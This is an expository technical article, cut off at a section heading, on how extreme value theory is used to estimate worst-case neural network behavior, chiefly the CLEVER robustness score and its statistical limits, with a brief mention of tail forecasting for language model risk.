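# Extreme value theory for estimating the worst-case behavior of neural networks

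## What does extreme value theory say about the largest of many samples?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values among many random samples. Hydrologists use it to estimate how high a river may rise in a century from only a few decades of records. Its central theorem is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. If the distribution of the maximum, after shifting and rescaling, approaches a fixed shape as the number of samples grows, that shape belongs to one of three families of distributions. A statistician can therefore fit a member of these families to the largest observed values and extend the fitted curve beyond them.

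Researchers have applied the theory to neural networks, whose behavior nobody can check on every possible input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to estimate how far an image can change before a classifier errs, and called the estimate the CLEVER score. The Gumbel-tail method, from 2025, uses the riskiest queries in a small test of a language model to forecast how risky the riskiest query will be in a much larger deployment.

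### Why counting failures is not enough

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent trials is (1 − p)^m. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After m trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/m, but no lower. For 1,000 trials the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million queries. Whatever the size of the test, a deployment a thousand times larger could still have about 3,000 failures.

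A pass-or-fail record throws information away. An engineer who notes only "no flood" for each of fifty years has fifty clean trials. Measurements of the water level would also show whether the worst year came within ten centimeters of the top of the dam or stayed ten meters below it, and how quickly levels become rarer as they get higher. Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, call the statistics of extremes "the art of extrapolation". Statisticians usually use it to estimate levels above the largest observation and the probabilities of events that do not appear in the sample.

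Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that a region without data holds no information, so any guarantee about it needs an additional assumption. Here the assumption is that the tail continues beyond the data in the same regular way it began. The limit theorem is the reason to think this assumption is often reasonable.

### The limit theorem

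Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent samples from a single distribution, and let F(x) be the probability that one sample is at most x. The survival function S(x) = 1 − F(x) is the probability that a sample exceeds x. The largest sample, Mₙ, is at most x exactly when all n samples are, so

P(Mₙ ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ = (1 − S(x))ⁿ ≈ exp(−n·S(x)),

where the approximation is good once S(x) is small. Only the tail matters in this formula. At levels where S(x) is far above 1/n the maximum almost certainly lies higher, and at levels where S(x) is far below 1/n it almost certainly lies lower. The level at which S(x) equals 1/n is the one-in-n quantile. On average one sample in n exceeds it, and the chance that at least one of n samples does so is about 63%.

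That would be enough if we knew S, but in practice nobody knows S at levels that no sample has reached. The theorem helps by narrowing down what S can look like. As n grows, Mₙ approaches the right endpoint, the largest value the distribution can produce, or grows without limit if there is no such value. To get a stable distribution, we have to subtract a centering constant bₙ from Mₙ and divide by a scale aₙ > 0.

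Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found the possible shapes in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko extended their result in 1943. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem has a condition and a conclusion. The condition is that some choice of aₙ and bₙ makes the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ converge to a limit G that does not pile all its probability on one point. The conclusion is that G, up to a change of location and scale, belongs to one of three families. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, write them as follows, with α a positive number:

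| Family | Limit distribution G(x) | Tail index ξ | Samples that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α), for x < 0 | −1/α | Approach a finite right endpoint like a power of the distance to it |
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)), for all x | 0 | Have a tail that falls off roughly exponentially |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)), for x > 0 | 1/α | Have a heavy tail that falls off like a power of x |

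The tail index ξ joins the three into one formula, the generalized extreme value distribution:

G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), wherever 1 + ξx > 0,

with the Gumbel formula as its limit when ξ tends to zero. Some authors write γ for ξ.

A short argument makes it plausible that there are only three families. The maximum of 1,000·n samples is also the largest of 1,000 separate maxima, each taken over n samples. If maxima have a limiting shape, the largest of 1,000 draws from that shape must have the same shape, shifted or rescaled. Very few distributions have this property. Taking the largest of k draws shifts a Gumbel distribution to the right by log k units of scale, stretches a Fréchet distribution by a factor of k^(1/α), and shrinks a reverse Weibull distribution toward its endpoint by that same factor. These rules can be used to extrapolate. With 1,000 times as many samples, a Gumbel maximum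 rises by log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 units of scale. For α = 2, a Fréchet maximum grows about 32-fold, and the gap between a reverse Weibull maximum and its endpoint shrinks to about 1/32 of its size.

### Two maxima worked out by hand

Take n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Here F(x) = x, so P(Mₙ ≤ x) = xⁿ. The maximum obviously approaches 1, and the natural question is how fast. Magnify the gap by n: the event n(1 − Mₙ) > y is the same as Mₙ < 1 − y/n, and its probability is

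(1 − y/n)ⁿ → e^(−y).

The magnified gap therefore follows a standard exponential distribution in the limit. *An elementary approach to extreme values theory* (Barbe, 2008) also uses this calculation. In the notation of the theorem, bₙ = 1, aₙ = 1/n and G(x) = eˣ for x < 0, which is the member of the reverse Weibull family with α = 1 and ξ = −1. The average gap is 1/(n + 1), or roughly 0.01 after a hundred samples and 0.00001 after a hundred thousand.

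Exponential samples behave quite differently. Their survival function is S(x) = e^(−x), and they have no right endpoint. Set bₙ = log n and aₙ = 1. Then

P(Mₙ ≤ x + log n) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−x)),

which is the Gumbel distribution. The maximum grows like log n, and its average is close to log n + 0.577. For a thousand samples this comes to about 7.5, and for a million samples to about 14.4. A thousandfold increase in sampling has not even doubled the worst case, yet the worst case never stops growing.

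### Two ways to fit a tail

The tail index of real data is unknown, so statisticians have to estimate it. The two standard methods differ in which samples they keep.

The block-maxima method applies the theorem directly. It divides the data into blocks of r samples, keeps the largest value in each block (the block maximum), and treats these maxima as draws from a generalized extreme value distribution with unknown location b, scale a and tail index ξ. Maximum likelihood estimation then finds the values of all three parameters that make the observed maxima most probable. The method suits records that already consist of maxima, such as the highest river level of each year. CLEVER also uses it, with batches of random samples as the blocks.

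The other recipe keeps every sample above a high threshold u and studies the excesses X − u. Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, established the limit for these excesses. As u rises toward the right endpoint, their distribution approaches the generalized Pareto distribution,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0,

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The scale σ depends on the threshold. The tail index is the same ξ as before, and it is easy to see why: taking logarithms in the limit theorem shows that n·S(aₙx + bₙ) tends to (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ), and dividing the survival function by its value at the threshold turns that expression into the generalized Pareto formula. The Gumbel-tail method belongs with this second recipe, since it works from the highest scores in a test.

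The generalized Pareto form also gives the tail index ξ a concrete meaning. If a sample has passed some high level v, it exceeds v by an average of (σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), for ξ below 1 (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*). When ξ is zero, this expected excess is the same for every v. When ξ is negative, it shrinks as v rises and reaches zero at the right endpoint. When ξ is positive, it grows with v, so a very bad case is a sign that much worse ones exist.

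The threshold u is hard to choose because a high one leaves few excesses and a noisy fit, while a low one includes ordinary samples that are irrelevant to the tail. Belzile and Davison suggest a practical minimum of about 20 excesses. They also reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing u, which suggests that none has become standard. Choosing the block size for block maxima involves the same trade-off.

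Specialists have tended to prefer the threshold method because the block-maxima method keeps only the largest value in each block, so it can discard other very large values. Bücher and Zhou found that neither method is better in general. Which estimator converges faster depends on the data's underlying distribution, and when both converge equally fast, block maxima typically give estimates with less variance but more bias.

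### From a fitted tail to an endpoint or a quantile

When the fitted ξ is negative, the generalized Pareto formula reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ, so the estimated right endpoint is u − σ/ξ, which is above u. For block maxima, the estimated endpoint is b − a/ξ. The threshold formula gives the correct endpoint for samples uniform between 0 and 1. Their excesses above a threshold of 0.9 are uniform between 0 and 0.1, which is a generalized Pareto distribution with σ = 0.1 and ξ = −1, so the endpoint is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

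A one-in-N quantile exists for any ξ. Suppose k of m samples exceed u, so that the chance of exceeding u is about k/m. Multiplying this chance by the generalized Pareto survival function, setting the product equal to 1/N and solving gives the formula in Engelke and colleagues, here in slightly different notation:

x_N ≈ u + (σ/ξ)·((N·k/m)^ξ − 1),

which becomes u + σ·log(N·k/m) when ξ = 0. The block-maxima counterpart is b + (a/ξ)·((N/r)^ξ − 1), for N much larger than the block size r.

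An invented example shows how much hangs on ξ. Let 50 of 1,000 samples exceed u = 2, and let σ = 0.5. Three values of the tail index then give:

| ξ | One-in-1,000 level | One-in-1,000,000 level | Right endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.62 | 5.31 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 3.96 | 7.41 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.39 | 11.75 | none |

The three tails are hard to tell apart at the edge of the data, but a thousandfold further out, the highest forecast is more than twice the lowest. Only one of the three tails has an endpoint. Fifty excesses are too few to determine which tail is right. The standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, a large-sample result that Belzile and Davison report for ξ above −1/2. With k = 50 and ξ near zero, this is about 0.14, so all three values of ξ in the table lie within one standard error of zero.

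This is also why anyone with good reason to believe that the tail index ξ is 0 will want to fix it at that value. Doing so removes the largest source of variance in the forecast, but if the belief is wrong, it introduces an error that more data will not remove.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem applies only if suitable aₙ and bₙ exist, and for some distributions they don't. A simple example is a pass-or-fail result coded as 0 or 1. As n grows, the probability that the maximum is 1 approaches 1, which leaves no shape to extrapolate from. A less obvious example is the number of heads in a row before the first tail in fair coin tosses, which has a geometric distribution. Doubling n raises the typical maximum by one, but the maximum is always a whole number, so between doublings its distribution keeps changing shape in a cycle and never converges. Barbe shows that no increasing transformation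 of the maximum, linear or otherwise, fixes this. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, has no limit either, according to *Rates of convergence for extremes of geometric random variables* (2015). Scores that are counts or have been coarsely rounded deserve some suspicion for this reason.

Where a limit exists, the theorem does not give the rate at which maxima approach it. Exponential and normal samples have the same Gumbel limit, but the error in the limit formula shrinks like 1/n for exponential samples and only like 1/log n for normal ones. Hall proved the normal rate in 1979 and showed that no other choice of aₙ and bₙ improves it. Halving 1/log n requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand to a million. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) shows that with the usual textbook constants convergence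 is slower still, by a factor of order (log log n)². Mathematicians have derived rates for many other distributions, and *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (2024) lists several, but each rate holds only for a particular distribution or class, so someone who does not know the distribution cannot look up the rate.

Because convergence is slow, a fitted tail index can differ from its limiting value. A normal variable has no right endpoint and its limiting tail index is zero, yet Belzile and Davison note that in practice the fitted index is negative. Their formula for the effective index at a finite level gives about −0.08 for a standard normal variable at its one-in-1,000 level, which is 3.09, and about −0.04 at its one-in-a-million level. Extrapolating from the first level to the second gives 5.14 with the limiting index, ξ = 0, and 4.66 with −0.08. The true value is 4.75, so the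 negative index gives the better quantile estimate, even though it also implies a right endpoint near 6.7 for a variable that has none. A fit can therefore be useful for estimating a one-in-a-million level but worthless for estimating the absolute maximum, which matters for CLEVER because it needs the endpoint.

Nor does a bounded variable have to be of reverse Weibull type. Fraga Alves and Neves stress that distributions with a finite right endpoint can have a Gumbel limit. A simple example is Y = E/(1 + E), where E is exponential. Y can never reach 1, and its survival function is exp(−y/(1 − y)), which vanishes near 1 faster than any power of the distance 1 − y. The maximum of n such values is about 1 − 1/(1 + log n + Z), where Z has the Gumbel distribution. For large n this is close to

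1 − 1/(1 + log n) + Z/(1 + log n)²,

a shifted and rescaled Gumbel variable, so the tail index is 0. The approach to the endpoint is painfully slow. After a million samples a uniform maximum lies about one millionth below 1, while the maximum of Y still lies about 0.065 below it. A reverse Weibull fit to such data rests on a false premise, even though the endpoint it looks for really exists.

The theorem also assumes that all samples, including future ones, are drawn independently from one distribution. Theorists can relax the independence assumption by adding parameters. The assumption of a single distribution is harder to relax, because the sample may contain no trace of some rare mechanism, and no fitting method can then detect it. For example, a score might be exponential except that, once in ten million draws, it jumps to 1,000. A test with a million draws has about a 90% chance of missing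 the jump, in which case its excesses will look exponential and the fit will put the one-in-a-billion level near 21. A deployment with a billion draws will produce the value 1,000 about a hundred times.

### What a neural network supplies as samples

An image classifier takes a list of pixel intensities and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Weng and colleagues worked with images of handwritten digits, which have 784 numbers each, and with photographs, which have 150,528. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. The prediction changes when a change to the image pushes the margin over any rival below zero. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the prediction changes.

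The size of the alteration needed depends on how steeply the margin can fall. The gradient of the margin is the list of its rates of change, one for each input number. The length of that list as a vector, called the gradient norm, is the steepest slope at a given point. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, can compute the gradient at any point quickly. Finding the largest gradient norm in a region around an image is harder, because nobody can exhaustively search a space of 150,528 dimensions. But it is easy to draw random points in the region and compute the gradient norm at each. These norms can serve as X₁, …, Xₙ, and their right endpoint is then the steepest slope in the region, which the CLEVER score is based on.

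Weng and colleagues argue that because the gradient norm is bounded, its limit distribution must have a finite right endpoint. The variable Y above is a counterexample. A bounded norm does have a finite maximum, but the limit is reverse Weibull only if the probability of exceeding a level near that maximum shrinks like a power of the remaining distance. Whether this holds depends on the network and the image.

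Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Because the output is sampled, the same query can produce a harmless response on one run and a harmful one on the next. The query a user sends and the response the model generates are therefore both sources of chance in a deployment.

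It matters which of these a study treats as the sample. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, drew one response to each of 30,000 prompts and had a separate classifier rate its toxicity between 0 and 1, so each sample is the rating of a single response. The Gumbel-tail method instead samples queries and scores each by the probability that a response to it shows a given behavior. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the method first transforms the score to a scale with no upper bound. The choice of scale is part of the model because it can change the tail index even when the ranking of samples stays the same. For example, if E is exponential, its tail index is 0, but e^E has a tail index of 1.

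## How does CLEVER turn sampled gradients into a robustness score?

The CLEVER score estimates the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's prediction. An attack searches for an adversarial example, so it can only give an upper bound on this distance. If it finds an example at distance 1, the minimum is at most 1, but a better attack may find a closer one. Weng and colleagues wanted a number that does not depend on the choice of attack, so they sought a lower bound instead. Their bound depends on the margin at the input and the steepest rate at which the margin can fall nearby. A single run of the network gives the margin, and extreme value theory is used only to estimate the steepest rate.

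### The Lipschitz guarantee

Let x₀ be an input that the classifier assigns to class c, and let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be its margin over a rival class j, where f_c and f_j are the two scores. The rival can overtake c only if g falls to zero. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of distance. After a change δ to the input, the margin is still at least

g(x₀) − L·‖δ‖,

which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below g(x₀)/L. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant of g. With a margin of 2 and a slope of at most 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can bring this rival level.

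"Size" can mean several things for a list of numbers, and the slope has to match the choice. The p-norm of a change is ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). For p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length, for p = 1 it is the sum of the changes to all pixels, and in the limit p = ∞ it is the largest change to any one pixel. Hölder's inequality bounds the effect of a small change δ on the margin:

|∇g·δ| ≤ ‖∇g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

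The gradient ∇g therefore needs the q-norm, known as the dual of the p-norm. As an invented example, take an image of two pixels with a margin of 2 and a gradient that equals (3, −4) everywhere:

| Size of a change | p | q | Gradient norm | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Largest change to one pixel | ∞ | 1 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Sum of the changes to all pixels | 1 | ∞ | 4 | 0.50 |

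In a real network the gradient varies from point to point. Imagine walking in a straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ. Each short step changes the margin by at most the step's length times the gradient norm at that point, so the whole walk changes it by at most ‖δ‖_p times the largest gradient norm on the way. Since an attacker may choose any direction, L has to be the largest gradient norm in a whole ball around x₀:

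L = max ‖∇g(x)‖_q over all x with ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ R.

This is the local Lipschitz constant, L. It bounds the slope only inside the ball, so the guarantee cannot reach beyond the ball's radius R, and the safe radius is min(g(x₀)/L, R). If the margin g(x₀) is 30 and L is 4, the ratio is 7.5, but with R = 5 the safe radius is 5. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) gives the same reason for the cap. It describes IBM's open-source library, which includes an implementation of CLEVER.

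This radius applies to a single rival class, which is enough if the concern is one specific mistake. To rule out every change of prediction, CLEVER computes the radius for each rival class and takes the smallest. The class with the second-highest score does not always have the smallest radius. If it has a margin of 2 and a slope of 4, its radius is 0.5, while a lower-scoring class with a margin of 3 and a slope of 10 has a radius of only 0.3.

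### Why a low estimate of the slope is dangerous

L is in the denominator, so an estimate that is too low produces a radius that is too large. Suppose the margin is 2 and the estimate of L is 4, but the slope reaches 10 somewhere in the ball. The reported radius is 0.5, but the guarantee covers only 0.2, so a change of 0.3 could flip the prediction. Overestimating L only makes the score too pessimistic.

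No sampled gradient norm can exceed the true maximum, L, and nearly all fall below it, so using the largest sampled norm tends to overstate robustness. CLEVER instead fits a reverse Weibull distribution and uses its right endpoint to estimate L. This distribution gives zero probability to values above its endpoint, so a maximum-likelihood fit has to put the endpoint above every value in the data. The resulting score is lower, and more cautious, than one that uses the largest sampled norm, though the fitted endpoint can still be below L.

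Such errors are hard to notice. Even with the exact L, the radius g(x₀)/L is only a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, because the margin rarely falls at its maximum rate along a whole path. In the example, the nearest adversarial input might lie at distance 0.9. The score of 0.5 would then look correct, even though the estimated slope was wrong by a factor of 2.5.

### The local bound before CLEVER

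Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved the local guarantee in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, a year before CLEVER. Earlier researchers had proposed a global Lipschitz constant, valid for all inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko object that an ideal classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and changes abruptly between them. The abrupt changes determine the global constant, so the safe radius is tiny even for an input deep inside a flat region. In their experiments, the local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. For a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere, the guarantee is tight, meaning the safe radius equals the minimum adversarial distortion.

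Their version of the theorem also maximizes min(g(x₀)/L, R) over R to find the best ball. A larger ball raises the cap R, but it can also raise L, which lowers g(x₀)/L. Suppose the margin g(x₀) is 2 and the steepest slope L in a ball of radius R is 2 + 4R. At R = 0.1, the slope is 2.4 and the ratio is 0.83, which the cap reduces to 0.1. At R = 5, the slope is 22 and the ratio is only 0.09. The best choice is R = 0.5, where the slope is 4 and both terms equal 0.5. CLEVER fixes R in advance instead of searching for the best value.

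Hein and Andriushchenko had no way to compute L for deep networks. They derived a computable upper bound for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and for networks with one hidden layer. In such a network, the gradient depends on how steeply each hidden unit responds to its input. This steepness has a known range within a ball of given radius, so the bound can use the worst value for each unit separately. The result is a true upper bound even if no single input produces all those worst values together. They note that the technique would work in principle for more layers, but the amount of computation grows rapidly because nearly every path through the network needs separate treatment.

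Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Integer programming methods can solve the problem exactly for some networks, but they require much more computation. CLEVER keeps the theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko but replaces the true maximum that the theorem requires with a statistical estimate, which lets it scale to larger networks but means it no longer provides a certificate.

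### The algorithm step by step

To compute the score for one input x₀ and one rival class j, Weng and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Choose the norm p, which fixes q, and the radius R. Form the margin g = f_c − f_j.
2. Draw a batch of points uniformly and independently from the ball of radius R around x₀.
3. At each point, use backpropagation to compute the gradient of g, and take its q-norm.
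4. Keep the largest norm in the batch and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many batches. This gives one block maximum per batch.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the block maxima by maximum likelihood, and use its right endpoint as the estimate of L.
7. Report g(x₀)/L or R, whichever is smaller.

The untargeted score, which covers every change of prediction, repeats all this for each rival class and takes the smallest result.

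The fit in step 6 has three free parameters: the endpoint, the scale and the exponent α, which sets the tail index ξ = −1/α. It therefore allows only negative tail indices, whereas a generalized extreme value fit could give a tail index of any sign. If the maxima followed a Gumbel distribution, the fit would still produce a finite endpoint. It could approximate the Gumbel shape only with a very large α and an endpoint far above the data, which would push the score toward zero.

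Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points and R = 5 in all their experiments. That requires 512,000 gradient evaluations for one image and one rival class, though the fit uses only the largest gradient norm from each batch. With ten classes, an image has nine rival classes, so the untargeted score requires about 4.6 million evaluations per image. They computed it only for the ten-class data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). For the larger ImageNet photographs, they chose three targets per image: a random class, the class the network considered least likely, and the strongest rival.

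On one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, a batch of 1,024 points took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a compact image classifier, 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer one, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. The full 500 batches would therefore take between 24 and 74 minutes per image and target class. With ResNet-50, taking the minimum over all 999 other ImageNet classes would take about four weeks per image on the same card. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500, except on an MNIST network whose units had an upper limit on their output, where more samples raised the estimated bound. They advise starting with few batches and doubling the number until the score stops changing. The score can still settle on a wrong value if every batch misses the same steep region.

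Uniform sampling can miss the steepest slope near the image because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the inner ball of radius 0.99R contains a fraction 0.99^3072 of the total volume, or about 4 in 10¹⁴. Almost every sample therefore lies within 1% of the surface, at a distance of nearly 5 from the image. For one of the CIFAR networks, the average Euclidean score was about 0.15, so the samples were more than thirty times as far from the image as the radius they were used to estimate. If the network is steepest near the image, the samples will miss that slope and the score may be too high, while a steeper slope far away will make the score unnecessarily low.

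### Networks with kinks

We assumed that the gradient exists everywhere on the path from x₀ to x₀ + δ. Most of the networks that Weng and colleagues tested use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, u) for an input u. The slope of this function jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, and its gradient does not exist on the borders between the linear pieces.

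The guarantee still holds with a small change to the definition of L. A straight line crosses only finitely many borders, because each crossing switches some unit on or off and there are finitely many combinations. The original argument works on each stretch between crossings, and adding the stretches gives the same bound. At a border, the argument uses the one-sided rate of change in the direction of travel, so Weng and colleagues define L as the largest one-sided rate over all points in the ball and all directions. Random samples almost never land exactly on a border, so the algorithm can still use ordinary gradients.

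The statistical side of the method is harder to repair. The gradient, and therefore its norm, is constant within each linear piece of the network. Weng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer of U ReLUs and d inputs, the gradient norm can take at most C(U,0) + C(U,1) + … + C(U,d) different values, where C(U,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. Three units and two inputs allow at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 values. Deeper ReLU networks also have finitely many pieces, and hence finitely many gradient norms. The largest norm in the ball therefore usually has some positive probability, however small, and a large enough sample will include it. The sample maximum then stops changing, so its limiting distribution is not a reverse Weibull, just as with pass-or-fail results.

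The fit can still be useful. With a hundred units and at least as many inputs, the formula allows 2¹⁰⁰ values, or about 10³⁰. A batch of 1,024 samples from such a distribution can look continuous, and a reverse Weibull curve may describe its maxima well. But the limit theorem no longer justifies using the curve to estimate the true endpoint. Doing so assumes that the pieces no sample reached continue the pattern of those the samples did reach.

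### Wood and Zhang's estimator

In 1996, before CLEVER, Wood and Zhang published a method for estimating the Lipschitz constant of a function of one variable by fitting a reverse Weibull distribution. Their method uses slopes between pairs of points, whereas CLEVER uses gradients. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the procedure, which draws n pairs of points, divides the change in output by the distance between the inputs for each pair, and keeps the largest slope. Repeating this m times gives m maxima, and the right endpoint of the reverse Weibull distribution fitted to them is the estimate.

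*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) explains why an endpoint is the right target. The slope between two points can never exceed the Lipschitz constant, so each sampled slope is an underestimate, and the constant is the upper endpoint of the slopes' distribution. For example, the function 1.5·sin(x) has a steepest slope of 1.5, at x = 0. The points 0.1 and 0.2 give a slope of 1.48, while 0 and 3 give only 0.07. In one dimension, it takes few random pairs to get two points that are close together and near the steepest place.

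Control engineers still use the method when they have measurements of a physical system but no formula for it. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) applies it and, like Weng and colleagues, infers the reverse Weibull family because the slopes are bounded. But a bounded variable can also have a Gumbel limit.

In high dimensions, the line between two random points almost never lines up with the gradient. For example, a linear function g(x) = w·x has gradient w everywhere, so a single gradient evaluation gives ‖w‖ exactly. If two points are drawn at random from a Euclidean ball instead, the slope between them is ‖w‖·|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and the line joining the points. That line has a uniformly random direction, so |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image this is 0.018, so the slope between a typical pair is less than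 2% of ‖w‖. The largest slope among 512,000 pairs is roughly 9% of ‖w‖, and a score based on it would be about twelve times too large.

Fitting the tail cannot recover the endpoint in high dimensions, because the data contain almost no information about where it is. The limit theorem still holds, since |cos θ| has a finite endpoint and behaves near it as the reverse Weibull case requires, with tail index −2/(d − 1). In three dimensions the index is −1, the same as for uniform samples, and the endpoint is easy to find. In 3,072 dimensions it is −0.00065. Five hundred block maxima are too few to distinguish this from zero, and a fitted distribution with index zero has no endpoint.

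*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) gives a bound that holds for nonlinear functions as well as linear ones. If a function on the d-dimensional unit cube has Lipschitz constant k, the slope between two uniformly drawn points exceeds t·k with probability at most 5·exp(−c·d·t²), where c is a positive constant that does not depend on the function. The number of points needed to observe a slope near k therefore grows exponentially with d.

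Weng and colleagues tested Wood and Zhang's estimator on their MNIST and CIFAR networks, and the scores were far too high. For a seven-layer CIFAR network with random target classes, slopes between pairs of points gave an average Euclidean score of 2.5, while gradient norms gave 0.146. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses numerical optimization to search for the smallest successful change, found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.37, so the slope-based score was nearly seven times too large to be a safe distance. For one MNIST network, the slope-based score averaged 52 before the cap. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with intensities between 0 and 1, so the largest possible change, from all black to all white, has a Euclidean distance of √784 = 28.

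At each point CLEVER samples, backpropagation gives the steepest slope over all directions, so CLEVER doesn't have to search for the steepest direction. But if the network is unusually steep only in a small part of the ball, random points may miss that part, just as random pairs would.

### Second-order CLEVER

The first-order guarantee assumes the margin could fall at its maximum rate from x₀ onward. A tighter analysis is possible when the network is smooth, because one gradient evaluation gives the exact slope at x₀ and the slope can grow only gradually with distance from there. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2018) uses this to derive a second bound.

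It requires a classifier whose scores are twice differentiable, for example a network with tanh or sigmoid units. The matrix of second derivatives of g, called the Hessian and written H, measures how quickly the gradient changes. Let γ = g(x₀) be the margin, b the norm of the gradient at x₀, and a the largest norm of H(x) in the ball. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − b·‖δ‖ − ½·a·‖δ‖².

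Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving the quadratic equation gives the safe radius

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a,

again with a cap at R. As before, the gradient needs the dual norm q. The theorem as printed has the p-norm for b, but its proof uses the q-norm, and for Euclidean distance the two coincide.

The curvature determines which bound is better. For example, if the margin is 2 and the slope in a ball of radius 1 is 1 at x₀ and reaches a maximum of 4 elsewhere, the first-order radius is 2/4 = 0.5. If a = 6, the second-order radius is (−1 + √25)/6 ≈ 0.67, which is larger because the slope can increase only gradually. If a = 30, it is (−1 + √121)/30 ≈ 0.33, which is smaller because the second-order formula allows the slope to grow past its actual maximum of 4. When both maxima are exact, both radii are safe, so one can use the larger.

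The margin γ and the gradient norm b are known, so only a has to be estimated. The procedure is the same as for L, with Hessian norms in place of gradient norms. For Euclidean distance, the required norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. Power iteration finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian and rescaling the result until the growth factor settles. This must be done at every sampled point, and the experiments were restricted to the Euclidean case, where the norm is relatively easy to compute. Underestimating a is unsafe in the same way as underestimating L. The method does not work for ReLU networks because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the estimate from samples would be a = 0, which doesn't account for the kinks.

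The experiments used a seven-layer network with tanh units and a validation accuracy of 72.6% on CIFAR-10. For both scores Weng and colleagues drew 100 batches of 200 points, or 20,000 points per image and target, and compared the scores image by image:

| Target class | Images where the first-order score was larger | Average gain on those images | Images where the second-order score was larger | Average gain on those images |
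|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 54% | 47% | 46% | 44% |
| Random | 76% | 55% | 24% | 68% |
| Runner-up | 18% | 77% | 82% | 58% |

For the least likely class, the first-order score averaged 0.057 and the second-order score 0.051, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.310. For random classes, the scores averaged 0.049 and 0.036, compared with 0.264 for the attack. So the second-order score clearly improved on the first-order score only for the runner-up class. On individual images, the two scores often differed by about half.

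Weng and colleagues interpret the close averages as agreement between the scores, and suggest that the second-order approximation is probably more accurate where it gives the larger value. That would follow if L and a were exact, since the larger of two valid lower bounds is closer to the true value. With estimated maxima, the second-order score can also be larger because sampling underestimated the maximum curvature more than the maximum slope. Both scores depend on 20,000 random points in the same kind of ball, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

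## How close does CLEVER come to the true distance to an adversarial example?

A CLEVER score should never exceed the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and it is more useful the closer it comes to that distance. Nobody can compute the true distance for large networks, but an exact solver can find it for very small ones. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance, and some methods can prove a lower bound. Researchers have compared CLEVER with all three.

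### Scores and attack distances in 2018

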